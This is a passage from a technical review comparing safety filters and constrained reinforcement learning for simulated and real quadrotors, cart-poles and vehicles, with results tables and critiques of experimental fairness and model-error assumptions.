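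These results fit the theorem, but the comparison leaves out the training of the fallback. The researchers trained it for two million steps before task training began, while the task policies had only 100,000 to 150,000. The claim of zero violations covers only task training. The fallback can be reused for other tasks with the same car and obstacles, but someone who wants to train on a real robot still needs to obtain one first. Safety Gymnasium also supplies no equations of motion, so the rollouts have to use the simulator itself, which means the filter's predictions have no model mismatch. A filter on a physical car would not have this advantage.

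Neither filter was perfect in the sense of the theorem. The rollout-based filter blocks an action whenever its learned fallback cannot recover, even if a better fallback could. It still matched plain SAC, which suggests that a filter can be somewhat too cautious without hurting performance on these two tasks.

### Cautious filters and filters with errors

A real filter usually works with a smaller set than Ω*. If it still leaves every action it accepts unchanged, the same proof applies with the smaller set in place of Ω*. Training behind the filter can then find the best policy that the filter permits, but it cannot recover performance that depends on actions the filter rejects.

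In the ceiling example, if the task is to get within 10 cm of the ceiling as quickly as possible, the best policy behind a perfect filter needs about 0.5 s. The hand-made barrier h = 2(1 − z) − ż limits the speed to twice the remaining gap, so the drone needs at least 1.15 s from the floor, however long the policy trains.

*FAITH* (October 2026) includes a similar test in which the exact answer is known. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within 1 unit of the origin, but the reward is highest 2 units away. The best safe controller has a return of −219.37. PPO trained behind an exact filter nearly matched it at −219.40, as the theorem predicts. Behind a barrier filter that ignored the acceleration limit, PPO reached only −241.39 at a cautious setting. At a looser setting the return rose to −187.46, but every episode broke the constraint. The test has only two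 state variables, but it is the most direct evidence that the quality of the filter determines how much performance is lost.

The 2024 drone results are compatible with the theorem. The highest return was 229.0 without a filter, for a policy trained with β = 0.01, and 214.1 with one, but the unfiltered policy broke the constraints. Some of the 15-point gap is due to the constraints themselves, which limit the return of any safe policy, and the rest may come from an overly conservative filter or incomplete training. The position limits can explain only a little of the gap, since a drone 10 cm from the reference still earns 98% of the reward for that step. The limits on speed and tilt may reduce the return more. Nobody has computed the best safe return for this task, so the size of each effect is unknown.

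It is more dangerous for a filter to accept some unsafe actions, because an agent that earns more reward near the limit can learn to use them. In the ceiling example, the filter with the wrong mass lets the drone rise 4 mm too high, and training with a reward for height would favour the commands that take it there. A filter with softened constraints has the same weakness if its penalties are too small.

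The condition that the filter stay the same is also easy to break. Filters that update their model during operation change over time. In the 2024 study, the filter accounted for one proposed action during training but two during evaluation, to reduce chattering. The change is minor, but the theorem strictly covers only the filter used in training.

*FAITH* uses the theorem of Oh and colleagues to justify its design, but states that it gives no guarantee for the learned filter it uses. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tries to reduce the drawbacks of a cautious filter by adjusting the filter to the policy. A cautious filter overrides a competent policy early and often, while a permissive one lets an unreliable policy reach the edge of the safe set, where the filter must intervene abruptly. The proposed filter therefore becomes stricter when a monitor estimates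 that the policy is less trustworthy in the current situation.

### Training behind the filter or adding it later

Later experiments mostly support training with the filter in place. In *FAITH*'s version of the circle task, training behind the filter gave a return of 19.20 and 100% safe episodes, compared with 8.96 and 98.4% without it. Yun and colleagues measured 41–45% worse tracking when they added their safety layer only after training.

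In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to games between two robots. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies, so neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. They tested the approach on simulated four-legged robots that race to each other's end of a small field and lose if they fall, leave the field or cause a collision.

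Policies trained behind a learned filter won 76.5% of their games, compared with 56.0% for the best competing method. Adding the same filter to the competing policies after training improved their safety by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training reduced the strongest competing method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that the competing policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupted them.

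The researchers' own policies were safe in only about 90% of games. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, but a learned filter for a robot with 12 joints and a hostile opponent is far from perfect. The researchers leave open how far an imperfect filter moves the players from an equilibrium.

The clearest counter-evidence comes from *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* by Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026). Their simulated drone learned to fly through narrow mazes by imitating an MPC controller that had access to the map, rather than by reinforcement learning. They trained one policy with the safety layer as its last stage and added the layer to the other only after training. Each policy made 108 test flights for every size of training set.

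| Training examples | Goals reached, trained with layer | Goals reached, layer added later |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 |
| about 83,000 | 96 | 102 |

None of these flights touched a wall. With little data, training the policy with the layer worked much better than adding the layer after training. The policy trained without the layer sometimes got stuck before a bend, where the layer reduced its command to zero. Because the drone had stopped, its sensor readings no longer changed, so the policy repeated the same command and the layer cancelled it again. With more data, adding the layer after training gave slightly better results.

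The reversal is less certain than a sample of 108 flights would normally make it. Every number in the table is a multiple of six, and the drone started each maze from six positions, so the six flights in a maze probably tended to succeed or fail together. The difference between 102 and 96 could then come from a single maze and a single training run. Still, imitation plausibly benefits less from training with a filter, because the MPC controller's commands already satisfied the same limits and a policy that copies it well learns to work within them. An agent that learns from reward has no such example and must learn from the filter's corrections which of its actions will reach the motors.

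## Simulation: provably safe methods against constrained reinforcement learning

The 2021 comparison in safe-control-gym included no agent trained under a cost budget, so it did not show how constrained reinforcement learning compares with safety filters. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, then compared provably safe methods with one another. They found 47 works with hard guarantees and sorted them by how each method deals with unsafe actions. In the ceiling example, the highest safe thrust at the 26th step is 0.29 N. If the policy proposes 0.40 N, *action replacement* substitutes a safe thrust, such as zero or a random value below 0.29 N, while *action projection* substitutes the nearest safe thrust, 0.29 N. *Action masking* lets the policy choose only from the safe range.

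All three methods maintained safety in tests on an inverted pendulum and a planar quadrotor with five RL algorithms. Replacement performed best on average, and a penalty for triggering the safety check improved training further. Replacement may have beaten projection because it explores more evenly. Projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries the edge far more often than the interior, whereas random replacement samples the whole range.

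According to Krasowski and colleagues, the main advantage of soft-constraint methods is that they do not need an explicit model. To find out how much less safe this makes them, researchers have to run them and provably safe methods on the same task.

### How PS2-RL works

In June 2026, Yun and colleagues compared provably safe methods with constrained reinforcement learning in simulation to test their own method, PS2-RL. It builds on backup control barrier functions, which rely on a simulated fallback that returns the robot to a small safe set. PS2-RL learns this fallback with reinforcement learning instead of using a hand-designed one.

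In phase I, the designer supplies the small safe set, called the *base set*. For the quadrotor, it is a region around a hover at 2 m, where a linear controller can hold the drone indefinitely. An agent then learns to reach this set from outside. If it arrives after N steps without breaking a constraint, its reward is β^N, with β = 0.99 for the quadrotor. Otherwise the reward is zero. The reward is 0.61 for arriving after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100, so the agent learns to recover quickly.

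The learned fallback doesn't need its own safety proof, because a state counts as safe only if the fallback doesn't crash from it in simulation. A badly trained fallback makes the safe set smaller, but the guarantee still holds within that set.

Phase II freezes the fallback and trains the policy for the actual task. The policy ends with a *control-invariant layer*, which solves a quadratic program to find the control input closest to the network's output that keeps the fallback available. For the quadrotor, this program has four inputs and 110 linear inequalities. The layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the network's output affects the corrected input.

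Yun and colleagues prove that the policy with this layer is safe for any network weights if the robot starts where the fallback works, the equations are exact and the control rate is high enough. Phase II therefore affects only how well the robot does its task. They also prove that the best policy with this layer is the best among all policies that the chosen fallback can certify, though a better safe policy may exist outside that class.

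### The lane and the loop

The first test task is lane keeping with a *unicycle*, a simple vehicle model whose three state variables are lateral position, speed and heading. The vehicle has to follow a sine wave with an amplitude of 2.5 m, but the lane extends only 1.8 m to either side of its center. In the second task, a quadrotor with ten state variables has to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 m, including a full flip. The top of the loop is at 3.5 m, above the 3 m ceiling. Both reference trajectories are designed to leave the safe set, for almost half of the time in the lane task and about a quarter of the time in the loop task.

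Yun and colleagues compared PS2-RL with seven alternatives. Two are SAC agents with a fixed penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each step that violates a constraint. SAC-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty during training, and CPO limits the expected cost at each policy update. CBF-RL uses a barrier filter during both training and flight. *Model predictive shielding* (MPS) switches to a learned recovery policy whenever the proposed action would make recovery impossible. The last is PS2-RL with a hand-designed fallback.

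Each method was trained with ten random seeds, and each resulting policy was tested in 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if no step breaks a constraint. The errors in the table are root-mean-square distances from the reference, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Loop: position error | Loop: safe episodes | Lane: lateral error | Lane: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
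| SAC, penalty 1 | 1.00 m | 47.3% | 0.53 m | 1.8% |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 1.14 m | 99.9% | 1.11 m | 100% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.94 m | 58.6% | 0.52 m | 30.0% |
| CPO | 10.62 m | 70.0% | 2.51 m | 64.2% |
| CBF-RL | 3.71 m | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% |
| MPS | 1.99 m | 100% | 0.68 m | 97.8% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 1.34 m | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL | 0.59 m | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% |

A vehicle that ignores the sine-wave reference and drives straight down the middle of the lane is always safe and has a lateral error of 1.77 m, about the same as CBF-RL. The lowest possible error for a safe vehicle is about 0.35 m, which it would achieve by following the reference to the edge of the lane and staying there until the reference returns. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 m is fairly close to this limit.

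A drone that stayed at the centre of the loop would always be 1.5 m from the reference, and CBF-RL, MPS and SAC-Lagrangian all had larger errors. The task has no floor, so a drone that switches its rotors off at the start and falls for two seconds counts as safe, with an error of about 12 m. CPO's error of 10.62 m is similar, which suggests that many of its safe episodes were not attempts at the loop.

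### Why penalties and budgets gave such different results

The reward explains most of the difference between the two fixed penalties. In the lane task, an agent loses 50(e/1.8)² points per step for a lateral error of e metres. When the reference is furthest outside the lane, a vehicle at the lane's edge is 0.7 m from it and loses 7.6 points. Following the reference out of the lane avoids this loss, and the low penalty deducts only 1 point. The agent therefore scores higher by breaking the constraint whenever the reference is more than about 25 cm outside the lane, so it isn't surprising that only 1.8% of episodes were safe.

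The penalty of 1,000 for leaving the lane is over a hundred times the largest reward the agent can earn in a single step. SAC explores with random actions, so a policy that drives close to the edge will sometimes cross it during training. The agent probably learned to stay far from the edge for this reason, which would explain why its error is twice that of PS2-RL.

SAC-Lagrangian and CPO used a cost of 1 for each step in violation and a cost limit of zero, which is formally a hard constraint. Because this limit allowed no violations, the poor safety results come from the training, which did not reliably find a policy that met the limit.

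Results also varied widely between seeds, which the averages do not show. In each task, both constrained methods had at least one seed with no safe episode. A Lagrangian agent has to raise its penalty until violations are no longer worthwhile, and some runs may have ended before that happened. CPO did not learn the lane task properly. Its average error was larger than that of driving straight ahead, and in one episode the vehicle ended up 77 m outside the lane.

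The success of the high penalty does not guarantee safety either. All ten lane policies trained with it were safe in every test episode, but another training run would produce a different policy. At 95% confidence, ten safe policies out of ten are still consistent with about a quarter of training runs producing a policy that fails such a test. PS2-RL's theorem applies to every seed, as long as its assumptions hold.

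### Why the filtered methods differed

CBF-RL was safe in both tasks but hardly followed the references. For the lane task, Yun and colleagues computed a barrier function with sum-of-squares programming, which gave a much too conservative safe set. For the quadrotor, they considered this impractical and used a high-order barrier function instead. Thrust appears in the second derivative of height and the rotation inputs appear only in higher derivatives, so this filter can change the thrust but cannot turn the drone.

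A filter that controls only thrust is badly suited to a loop, because when the drone is tilted by 90°, its thrust acts sideways and has no immediate effect on its height. The CBF-RL formula also ignores actuator limits. Yun and colleagues clipped its output to the permitted range, and a clipped input may no longer satisfy the barrier condition. The 100% test result in the loop is therefore not backed by a proof.

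MPS broke the constraint in 2.2% of lane episodes, although it is a provably safe method. Yun and colleagues attribute this to chattering. The task policy was trained without the shield, so it kept driving towards the edge and the shield kept switching abruptly to recovery.

Chattering alone should not make an exact shield unsafe, because every action the shield accepts leads to a state from which recovery still works. Some assumption of the proof must also have failed, possibly the one about starting states. Yun and colleagues selected these states by checking that the PS2-RL fallback could recover from them, and they used the same sampler for the baselines. The recovery policy of MPS was trained separately and may have failed from some of those states, in which case the shield can only apply a linear controller, with no guarantee of recovery. In the loop, MPS was always safe, but it switched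 to recovery far below the ceiling and stopped following the reference.

The two versions of PS2-RL differ only in the fallback, so theirs is the cleanest comparison in the study. The hand-designed fallback recovered the drone from 60% of a set of states relevant to the loop, and the learned one from 84%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. The learned fallback's larger safe set lets the drone fly higher and faster before the layer intervenes, and the position error fell by more than half.

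The method also kept all 10,000 episodes safe when two walls were added to the ceiling constraint, with a position error of 0.74 m. Training the loop policy took nearly 13 hours on one graphics card, plus 40 minutes for the fallback. A decision in flight takes 0.62 ms, well within the 20 ms control step.

### A blended controller on a safe-control-gym quadrotor

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, count violations during training, where constrained learners are at their weakest. Their method, AutoSafe, has no sudden switch between the policy and a safe controller. It applies the mixture

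u = (1 − λ) u_π + λ u_safe,

where u_safe comes from a linear feedback controller. The weight λ is near zero well inside an ellipsoidal safe set and rises to one at its boundary. The agent learns how sharply λ rises. As λ increases, the random variation in the agent's actions shrinks along with its influence, so the robot explores less when it is close to danger.

One task uses the 3D quadrotor model from safe-control-gym. The drone must fly to a point 1.7 m away without leaving a large box. The table gives the average return and the number of violations over a million training steps for five of the eight methods tested.

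| Method | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe | 740.8 | 0 |
| Simplex (hard switch to the same safe controller) | 17.5 | 50 |
| CBF filter | 132.4 | 877 |
| SAC | 0.6 | 2,437 |
| Lagrangian method | 0.0 | 262,756 |

Most of the competing methods did not learn to fly, so the differences are less decisive than they look. The reward falls off exponentially with the squared distance to the target, and a drone that hovered at its starting point for all 1,000 steps would earn about 50 points. SAC, Simplex and the Lagrangian method all earned less. The Lagrangian agent also had over a hundred times as many violations as plain SAC, which has no safety mechanism. A working Lagrangian method should not do that, so the result is weak evidence about constrained reinforcement learning in general.

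The CBF baseline has a more basic problem, which tuning can't fix. Cao and colleagues report that its quadratic program was often infeasible and that further tuning was beyond the scope of their work. They used the distance to each wall as the barrier function. As with the gap 1 − z in the ceiling example, this distance's rate of change depends on velocity but not on thrust. The filter's condition therefore doesn't restrict thrust, and no thrust can satisfy it when the drone is moving too fast towards a wall. A barrier that includes velocity could fix this.

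The comparison between AutoSafe and Simplex is more informative because both use the same safe controller and safe set. Cao and colleagues explain that hard switches disrupt learning because the executed action no longer depends on what the agent proposed. In a cart-pole experiment, the Simplex agent's value estimates had larger errors when its target was further from the point the safe controller steered toward, and learning stalled. With a larger safety margin, Simplex also had no violations on the quadrotor, but its return was still only 22.7, compared with 693.8 for AutoSafe with the same margin.

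### A constrained learner with a model

In most of these comparisons, the filters have the equations of motion and the constrained learners do not. Tan and colleagues removed the learners' disadvantage in October 2026 by training a quadrotor policy through a differentiable simulator. Their Lagrangian method can calculate exactly how a change in the policy would alter the simulated flight and its smooth maximum cost. The policy also receives the position and radius of every obstacle.

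They tested it in 10,240 scenarios in which a drone had to fly between four cylindrical obstacles to reach a goal. The drone reached the goal every time but collided in 0.44% of flights (about 45). This is far better than the constrained learners did in the other studies, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

The way the method combines flights helps to explain the remaining collisions. It takes a smooth maximum over a batch of 256 flights, but with a setting that keeps the result fairly close to an average. Suppose 255 flights have a cost of 0.2 and one grazes an obstacle, with a cost of about 1. The combined cost is

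(1/5) log[(255 e^(5 × 0.2) + e^(5 × 1))/256] ≈ 0.24,

well below the limit of 0.35. One collision per batch, a rate of 0.39%, barely registers.

Tan and colleagues also tested CGPO, a constrained method that uses the simulator's gradients but limits the sum of the costs over a flight. With a limit of 5, it reached the goal in only 10.3% of flights. With a limit of 40, it reached the goal in 97.7% but collided in 92.75%. The sum is a poor measure of collisions, because a long flight at a moderate distance from obstacles can have the same total cost as a short crash. In random pairs of one flight with a collision and one without, the sum is higher for the flight with the collision about 70% of the time, while the smooth maximum is higher for it 99.8% of the time.

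Fixed penalties again gave mixed results. In Tan and colleagues' own set-up, a penalty weight of 4 led to collisions in 99% of flights. A weight of 32 reduced collisions to 0.29%, but the drone reached its goal only 19.4% of the time. The adjustable weight started at 8 and ended at 2.29, below the fixed weight of 4 that had failed. The policy may have learned to avoid obstacles while the weight was high and kept doing so as it fell.

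An earlier method with a different fixed penalty, B2N, had no collisions and reached every goal, but its flights were less efficient, with a task cost of 1.70 against 1.17. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of obstacles and moved them closer together, B2N reached the goal in 58.3% of flights and the constrained policy in 99.0%. They did not test a safety filter, so the study does not show whether one would have prevented the last 0.44% of collisions without an unacceptable loss of performance.

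### How fair the comparisons are

Researchers tend to spend more effort on their own method than on its competitors. To limit this bias, Yun and colleagues used the same rewards, seeds and network sizes where possible, tried many settings for CBF-RL and gave MPS a longer recovery horizon than PS2-RL. But they trained the baselines largely with PS2-RL's settings, which may not suit the other algorithms. CPO in particular often needs more data, as Oh and colleagues found in their car experiments.

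The quadrotor policy in PS2-RL also started from a policy that could already fly the loop. So did the penalty agents, and Yun and colleagues tried CBF-RL with and without this starting policy. They do not mention using one for CPO or SAC-Lagrangian. Learning a flip from scratch while keeping to a limit of zero is much harder, so part of the gap may come from the difference in starting points.

Two penalty weights, 1 and 1,000, are too few to test the simplest baseline well. By the calculation above, a weight of 20 would already make the penalty for leaving the lane exceed the reward gained by doing so at any single step. An agent trained with that weight might have tracked the sine wave better than the one with a weight of 1,000 and still have been safe in most episodes. In the 2024 training study with the figure-eight, a policy trained with a well-chosen penalty came within 2% of the return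 of one trained with a safety filter.

PS2-RL and the constrained learners differ more in the information they have than in their tuning. PS2-RL has exact equations, a certified base set and a fallback trained for five million steps before the 1.5 million steps of task training. Yun and colleagues reply that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They are right, and an engineer who has a good model should use it, but their results show the combined value of a model and a filter and cannot separate the two. A fairer test would give the simulator's gradients to a constrained learner, as Tan and colleagues did, and compare it with PS2-RL on the same loop.

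Filters also have an advantage when the reference trajectory leaves the safe set. In both of Yun and colleagues' tasks, the agent gets more reward by breaking the constraint, and they chose the reward weights for tracking alone. A constrained learner has to learn from experience how to balance the reward against the constraint, while a filter blocks unsafe actions so the agent never has to make that trade-off. In the 2021 cart-pole task, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide, even plain PPO learned to break the constraints less often.

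Still, such references are a reasonable stress test. Operators give robots commands that they cannot follow safely, and a test that never requires the filter can't show how good it is. The results support using a filter when the task pushes the robot against its limits, but they are weaker evidence for tasks that rarely bring it near them.

### Tests with a wrong model

Yun and colleagues did not test PS2-RL with a wrong model, and they name uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work. The layer uses the same equations as the robot simulation, so the 100% result confirms that the implementation matches the theorem under the theorem's assumptions.

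Halfway up the loop, the drone is at 2 m and rising at 4.5 m/s. With its rotors off it would coast to 3.03 m, just above the ceiling, so it has to turn over and push itself downwards. The model assumes that the drone rotates at the commanded rate immediately. Under this assumption, if it turns by 90° at the maximum rate with its rotors off and then applies full thrust, it stops after 0.49 m. If a real drone started to turn only 50 ms later, it would need 0.63 m, and a fallback manoeuvre designed to stop just below the ceiling would hit it.

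The AutoSafe study comes closer to testing a wrong model, because its safe controller and safe set come from a linear approximation of the quadrotor's nonlinear dynamics. When the method used the whole certified set, it still averaged one violation per training run. With a margin that kept the quadrotor further inside the set, the violations disappeared and the return rose from 498 to 741.

Tan and colleagues transferred their policy to Gazebo, a more detailed simulator with a separate low-level flight controller. Over 100 flights, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from an average of 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97 mm. They suggest treating obstacles as slightly larger during training, which is the same remedy as tightening a filter's constraints.

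## Flights with real quadrotors

Even a detailed simulator like Gazebo can leave out draughts, radio delays or missed computing deadlines. Real flights include these effects, so they test whether the model's error stays within the bound that every hard guarantee assumes. They also show how roughly a filter can control a quadrotor even when its proof is sound.

### Why one-step filters chatter

A standard predictive filter minimises only the change to the next input, not the size of later corrections in its plan. It therefore lets a drone approach a limit at full speed and then corrects it sharply. The correction pushes the drone away from the limit, the filter accepts the policy's next command again, and the drone returns.

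Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treat this chattering as a safety problem as well as a nuisance. The bound on model error comes from test flights, and rapid switching can cause larger errors than any seen in those flights. A chattering filter can therefore take the robot outside the conditions under which its safety proof holds.

In 2023 they proposed counting the corrections over M steps instead of one. Their filter minimises

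w(0)‖π(x̂₀) − ū₀‖² + … + w(M − 1)‖π(x̂_{M−1}) − ū_{M−1}‖²,

where ūⱼ is the planned input j steps ahead and π(x̂ⱼ) is the command the policy would probably give at that step. The weights w(j) = 0.85ʲ give later corrections less influence, and M = 1 gives back the standard filter.

Suppose the policy commands 0.40 N at two successive steps, and the drone stays safe only if the filter removes a total of 0.20 N. The one-step filter leaves the first command unchanged and removes all 0.20 N from the second. With M = 2, the filter removes about 0.09 N and then 0.11 N, because the penalty grows with the square of each correction, so two small corrections add up to a lower penalty than one large one.

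The filter predicts the policy's commands by running the policy on the nominal model for M steps. A wrong prediction can make the corrections larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds because the constraints and the terminal set are unchanged. This version would not work with a human pilot because the filter must be able to query the controller.

A multi-step filter (M > 1) also changes some commands that are safe at the current step. Oh and colleagues' theorem about training assumes a perfect filter, which leaves safe actions unchanged, so it does not cover multi-step filters.

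### The simulated cart-pole

Earlier work had described chattering only qualitatively, so the 2023 study introduced ways to measure it. The main one is the *norm of the input's rate of change*. Each difference between successive inputs is divided by the length of a time step and squared, and the norm is the square root of the sum. The study also reports the largest correction, the combined size of all corrections, and the number of steps on which the filter changed the input by more than 10%. A low count is not necessarily good, since a filter can intervene rarely but make large corrections when it does.

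In safe-control-gym, a cart-pole had to follow a sine wave while its pole stayed within 9.2° of vertical. LQR, PPO and SAC controllers ran at 15 Hz with safety filters that used a 20-step horizon. Compared with the one-step filter, the multi-step filter reduced the input's rate of change by up to 73%, the largest correction by up to 52% and the combined size of the corrections by up to 25%. The one-step filter chattered even though the nominal model was almost exact.

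For the simulation, the researchers kept only starting states from which the unfiltered controller broke constraints at least five times and the one-step filter could keep the cart-pole safe. The experiment therefore compares smoothness and cannot show that the multi-step filter prevents more violations.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, a penalty on every change of input, which another group had used for miniature racing cars. It smoothed the motion about as well as the multi-step filter, but it altered a fast, safe command signal that the multi-step filter did not change. Compared with the one-step filter, solving the problem took about 60% longer with the multi-step filter at M = 10 and 45% longer with the penalty.

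### The Crazyflie flights

The team then flew the filters on a Crazyflie 2.0. They knew of only one earlier predictive safety filter on a real robot, the one for racing cars. An LQR controller, rather than a learned policy, sent position targets to the drone 25 times a second, and the drone's onboard controller tracked them.

The reference was a horizontal sine wave with an amplitude of 1.5 m, but the permitted region ended at 0.75 m, so the reference was out of bounds two thirds of the time. Its top speed of 0.94 m/s was nearly twice the permitted 0.5 m/s. Each filter was tested in five flights from the same starting point.

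| Filter | Input rate of change (m/s) | Combined corrections (m) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| One-step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One-step with penalty on input changes | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Multi-step, M = 2 | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Multi-step, M = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Multi-step, M = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

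Near the boundary, the drone swung by an average of 16.3 cm from peak to peak with the one-step filter and 3.6 cm with M = 10. With M = 10, the filter intervened on 39% of steps instead of 15%, but its corrections were small enough that their combined size fell by almost a third. The smaller swings justify the more frequent interventions when the reference keeps pushing the drone against its limits, as it did here.

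The drone did not come very close to its position limits with either filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute this to the strict speed limit and the model error, which was far greater than in simulation.

### Measuring the model error

The researchers determined the error bound from the test runs used to identify the robot's model. They compared each measured state with the one-step prediction and took the largest distance between the two. The bound was 0.0014 for the simulated cart-pole and 0.0449 for the Crazyflie, about 32 times as large. They then assumed in the filter that no error would exceed this bound in any direction.

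This assumption is conservative for position, because it allows an error of 4.5 cm per step when a drone at the speed limit travels only 2 cm in that time. But for velocity it allows an error of only 4.5 cm/s, and a gust could easily cause a larger one.

Future errors can exceed the largest error recorded so far. If a team records 5,000 steps and then flies 500 more under identical conditions, the chance that the new flight contains the largest error of all is 500/5,500, or about 9%, assuming the errors are independent. A low battery or a chattering filter would change the conditions and could make a larger error more likely.

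In their 2024 study of training behind a filter, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a worst error of 0.1267 for the real drone. Because there were many outliers, they set the filter's bound to 0.0515, the mean error plus three standard deviations. The drone's tilt limit was 0.25 rad, so a margin of 0.1267 would have removed half of it after one step and left little room to fly, while 0.0515 removes a fifth.

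The filter's assumption was therefore false for data the researchers already had. If the errors were normally distributed, about one step in 740 would exceed the chosen bound, or about one every two 15-second flights. The outliers suggest that the true rate was higher, and for an arbitrary distribution Cantelli's inequality allows up to 10% of steps. Each such error can invalidate the plan that the recursive feasibility proof relies on. The researchers had also softened the constraints, so the solver returned a command even when no safe plan existed.

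The study reports that softening the constraints made the real flights possible. But the hard guarantee no longer applies, so the evidence is empirical and limited to five flights per controller on one figure-eight. The published flight results include returns and smoothness but no count of violations. The study's statement that no violations occurred during evaluation refers to the simulation.

The team identified the drone's model from flights of unfiltered policies. This is acceptable for a drone weighing about 30 g, but a larger robot might need some protection before anyone has measured its error.

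### Barrier filters between samples

The proof for barrier filters assumes that the filter updates the input continuously. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, tested what happens otherwise on a Crazyflie 2.1 that moved only vertically and had to stay off the floor. They used the barrier function

h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4ż²,

which allows the drone to hover between about 0.25 m and 2 m and limits its speed to 0.5 m/s.

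Thrust affects ḣ only through the term −8ża, where a is the vertical acceleration. This term is zero when the drone is at rest, so the filter accepts any thrust, even at the lower edge of the safe set. With continuous updates, the filter would react as soon as the drone began to sink, but a real computer holds the unsafe command until the next reading.

In the flight test, the policy commanded a thrust 5% below hover thrust. The standard filter switched rapidly between 14% below hover thrust, which was lower than the policy's command, and 37% above hover thrust, and the drone left the safe set.

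Brunke and colleagues flew three remedies:

- A penalty that pulls the command towards hover thrust when thrust has little effect on h kept the drone in the safe set and reduced the chattering to at most 2% of hover thrust.
- A rotated version of the safe set prevented both chattering and violations.
- A smaller set with five straight sides also prevented chattering. The drone briefly left this smaller set but stayed inside the original one, possibly because of model error or the long interval between commands, which the paper gives as 0.167 s.

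Later that year, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) showed in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* that the problem is common. If the input acts in the same direction in every state, a single smooth barrier function for a closed and bounded set always has states where the filter accepts any input. The gradient of h takes every direction around such a set, so it is somewhere perpendicular to the effect of the input. The ceiling barrier 2(1 − z) − ż avoids this only because its safe set has no lower limit.

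Their solution uses two overlapping ellipses, one centred on a climb of 2.5 m/s and the other on a descent of 2.5 m/s. The safe set is the lens-shaped overlap, and the drone is at rest at its two tips. At the lower tip, one barrier condition forbids downward acceleration and the other upward acceleration, so the filter allows only hover thrust. On a real quadrotor at 60 Hz, the filter with one barrier oscillated and left the safe set, but the filter with two kept the drone inside.

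Brunke and colleagues also derived how often a filter must update to keep its guarantee. For a simple simulated system, the guarantee held at 10,000 updates per second with a small extra margin. At 100 updates per second, the required margin was so large that the quadratic program had no solution. With the margin removed, the filter behaved almost as well at 100 updates per second as at the higher rate. The theoretical requirement may therefore be much stricter than necessary, but the proof does not cover filters that work at 60 or 100 updates per second.

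### The IROS 2022 competition

The robot competition built on safe-control-gym took place at IROS, a large robotics conference. According to the organisers' page *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, 36 teams registered and nine took part in the final phase.

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and the winning entries. The Crazyflie had to pass through a series of gates in a fixed order, and its controller received a gate's exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it. Four simulated levels gradually added unknown mass and inertia, changes to the positions of gates and obstacles, and new random conditions in every episode. The fifth level used real drones in Toronto.

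Only runs without a collision or constraint violation counted as successful. At each level, the three best teams received 20, 10 and 5 points for safety and speed. Teams could earn the same number of points for using little flight data and learning time.

| Team | Method | Safety and speed points | Efficiency points | Time on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² | polynomial path, replanned near each gate | 50 | 100 | about 11 s |
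| Ekuflie | MPC that maximises progress along a path | 65 | 50 | about 21 s |
| USTC | planned smooth path, with a neural network to estimate the mass | 60 | 25 | 15.9 s |

None of the three used reinforcement learning to fly the drone. H² won overall, despite having the fewest points for safety and speed, because its conventional planner received the maximum efficiency score at every level. Participants said that the scoring penalised time spent learning, that the scenarios were not diverse enough to require learning, and that the compulsory onboard controller limited what a learned method could change. The ranking is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning. On the real drones, however, H² also got the most safety and speed points.

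The main problem in transferring the controllers to real drones was computing time. The simulation set no strict time limit on a controller's calculations, but in flight they must finish in real time. Ekuflie did best on the two hardest simulated levels, with runs of 10 to 11.5 seconds. On the real drone its optimiser was too slow, so the controller switched to a more conservative method and its runs took about twice as long. USTC's controller also did worse than in simulation.

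Safety transferred from simulation to the real drone better than speed did. Teetaert and colleagues repeated each finalist's run ten times in simulation and ten times on the real drone, and found similar paths. But ten flights are too few to reliably reveal a rare failure. In 100 simulated runs at the hardest level, Ekuflie's controller collided in 2% and violated a constraint in 4%. At that collision rate, there is an 82% chance that ten flights would include no collisions.

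*Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers later used the same software in university courses. All eight student teams in Toronto completed the course. In repeated flights of five teams' solutions, the real path differed from the simulated one by about 9 cm on average, and the maximum difference averaged 31 cm. The gap grew as the students flew faster, and some drones crashed on aggressive trajectories that had worked in simulation.

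### Newer filters in flight

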